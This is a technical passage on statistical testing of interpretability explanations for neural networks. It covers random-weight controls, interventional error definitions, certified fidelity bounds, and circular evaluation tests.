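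The paper proposes a test that works with any method:

1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits, such as the correlation between attributions and measured effects.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights.
4. Count the copies, k, that score at least as well as the trained network, and calculate p = (1 + k) / (1 + B).

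If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. The paper adds that no dead salmons can remain after this test if all the weights are random. This claim is too strong, because at a threshold of 0.05 up to one random network in 20 will still pass.

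The paper's own experiments use probes and compare each trained model with 100 random copies. In the first, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only the middle layers beat the random copies. In the third, probes predicted the location of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The word embeddings, which the model looks up before its first layer, explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38 per cent, and the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random layers.

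These results show how much a probe can find in the words alone. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and that information survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore correctly detect this information in the trained layers even if training did not teach the model to compute it. The experiments do not test any causal method, since probes only observe activations.

The right control depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything. A very small p-value shows only that the explanation fits the trained network better than it fits the randomised ones, so it may still fit the trained network badly.

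For that reason the paper also defines the error of an explanation. Let q be a causal question about the network, such as what it would output if a certain activation were set to zero, and let D measure the difference between two answers. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer, the answer e gives)

This definition formalizes accuracy as agreement under stated interventions, and it includes the distribution of questions. Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are swaps of activations and D is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them. When at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that do so but can't increase it.

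### Error bounds for a causal claim

A researcher can try only some of the possible inputs and interventions, so any measured accuracy is an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July 2026, shows how to attach an error bound to it. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur. Each test then draws one of each at random, applies the intervention to both the network and the explanation, and records whether they agree. After n tests, with a number fixed in advance, the true rate of agreement lies within

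√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, this is 0.043.

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied, which makes this bound invalid. One remedy is to replace δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These probabilities add up to δ over all possible values of n, so the bound holds however often researchers check. After 1,000 tests, the corrected bound is 0.095, more than twice as wide as the original.

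In a more precise method, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true rate. The method rules out a value once the gambler has multiplied the stake by 20 betting against it. If the value is correct, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 per cent. The method needs far fewer tests when the results hardly vary.

The main example is a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. The explanation is a smaller network that keeps only the 256 neurons whose activations vary most. A test takes two pictures and replaces each of these 256 activations, with a probability of 0.1, by its value for the other picture. It does this in both networks and checks whether they name the same digit. The table also includes a smaller network made of 256 randomly chosen neurons:

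| Neurons kept | Agreement, swap probability 0.1 | Tests needed to certify at least 90% | Agreement, swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most variable | 99.0% | 64 | 68.9% |
| Random | 95.4% | 249 | 52.1% |

After only 64 tests, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that the first explanation agrees with the network at least 90 per cent of the time. The simpler bound needs 1,141 tests. But the guarantee covers only mild interventions, which swap about 26 neurons on average. With about 128 swaps, agreement falls to 68.9 per cent. At this higher swap probability, the result also depends on how agreement is measured. In a separate comparison, fidelity was 0.67 based on matching digits but 0.58 based on the full output probabilities.

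The random selection also receives a certificate, even though its neurons were not chosen for their importance. Mild swaps may often leave the network's predicted digit unchanged, and an explanation that ignored the swap would then still agree with the network. A certificate therefore needs a control for comparison, such as the score of a random selection or of an explanation that always predicts no change. The bound also applies only to average agreement, so an explanation that agrees with the network 99 per cent of the time can still fail on every picture of an unusual kind that makes up 1 per cent of the data.

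A researcher can look for an explanation's failures by directing some of the tests towards interventions that seem likely to expose them. If a test is twice as likely to be chosen as the claim specifies, its result counts half as much, which keeps the estimate correct. In the experiments, this rarely saved time. To show that one poor explanation agreed with the network less than 70 per cent of the time, a search guided by earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling.

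A researcher who tests many candidates and reports the best should also correct for the number tested. For all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, this means dividing the permitted error probability by 144. According to the paper, even a perfect estimate does not establish that the explanation has found the right causal structure. In the task of completing a sentence with the right name, restoring 3 heads recovered 96.4 per cent of the normal margin and restoring 13 recovered 97.2 per cent. Both sets passed the 90 per cent threshold after about 100 tests, so passing it does not show which set is the mechanism.

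### Circular tests

An explanation method can also score well because the test repeats the method's own calculation. If a test of occlusion covers the same patches with the same grey, the predicted and measured values will be identical. Integrated gradients likewise pass any test of completeness because their formula guarantees it. These scores confirm that the software works, but they are not evidence that one method explains the network better than another.

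Distributed alignment search is a subtler case because researchers score it on the same kind of swap it learned from. Testing on new examples guards against memorisation, but not against relying on a pathway that is active only during the swap, as the planted pathways showed. The training requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* has a similar weakness, since a good score may not carry over to interventions that the training did not cover.

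The remedy is to test an explanation on interventions that were not used to produce it. An attribution computed with grey patches can be tested with inpainted ones, and an attribution computed by changing single inputs can be tested by changing pairs. Testing pairs would show that the occlusion scores of zero for the refused applicant are misleading. The 2019 test of the recurrent network was partly independent because it replaced inputs with random noise, which neither of the two methods it compared had used.

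*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework does not stop a researcher from choosing test interventions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper asks only that researchers report their choice. Fixing the interventions before computing any explanation would be a stronger safeguard and would require no extra computation.
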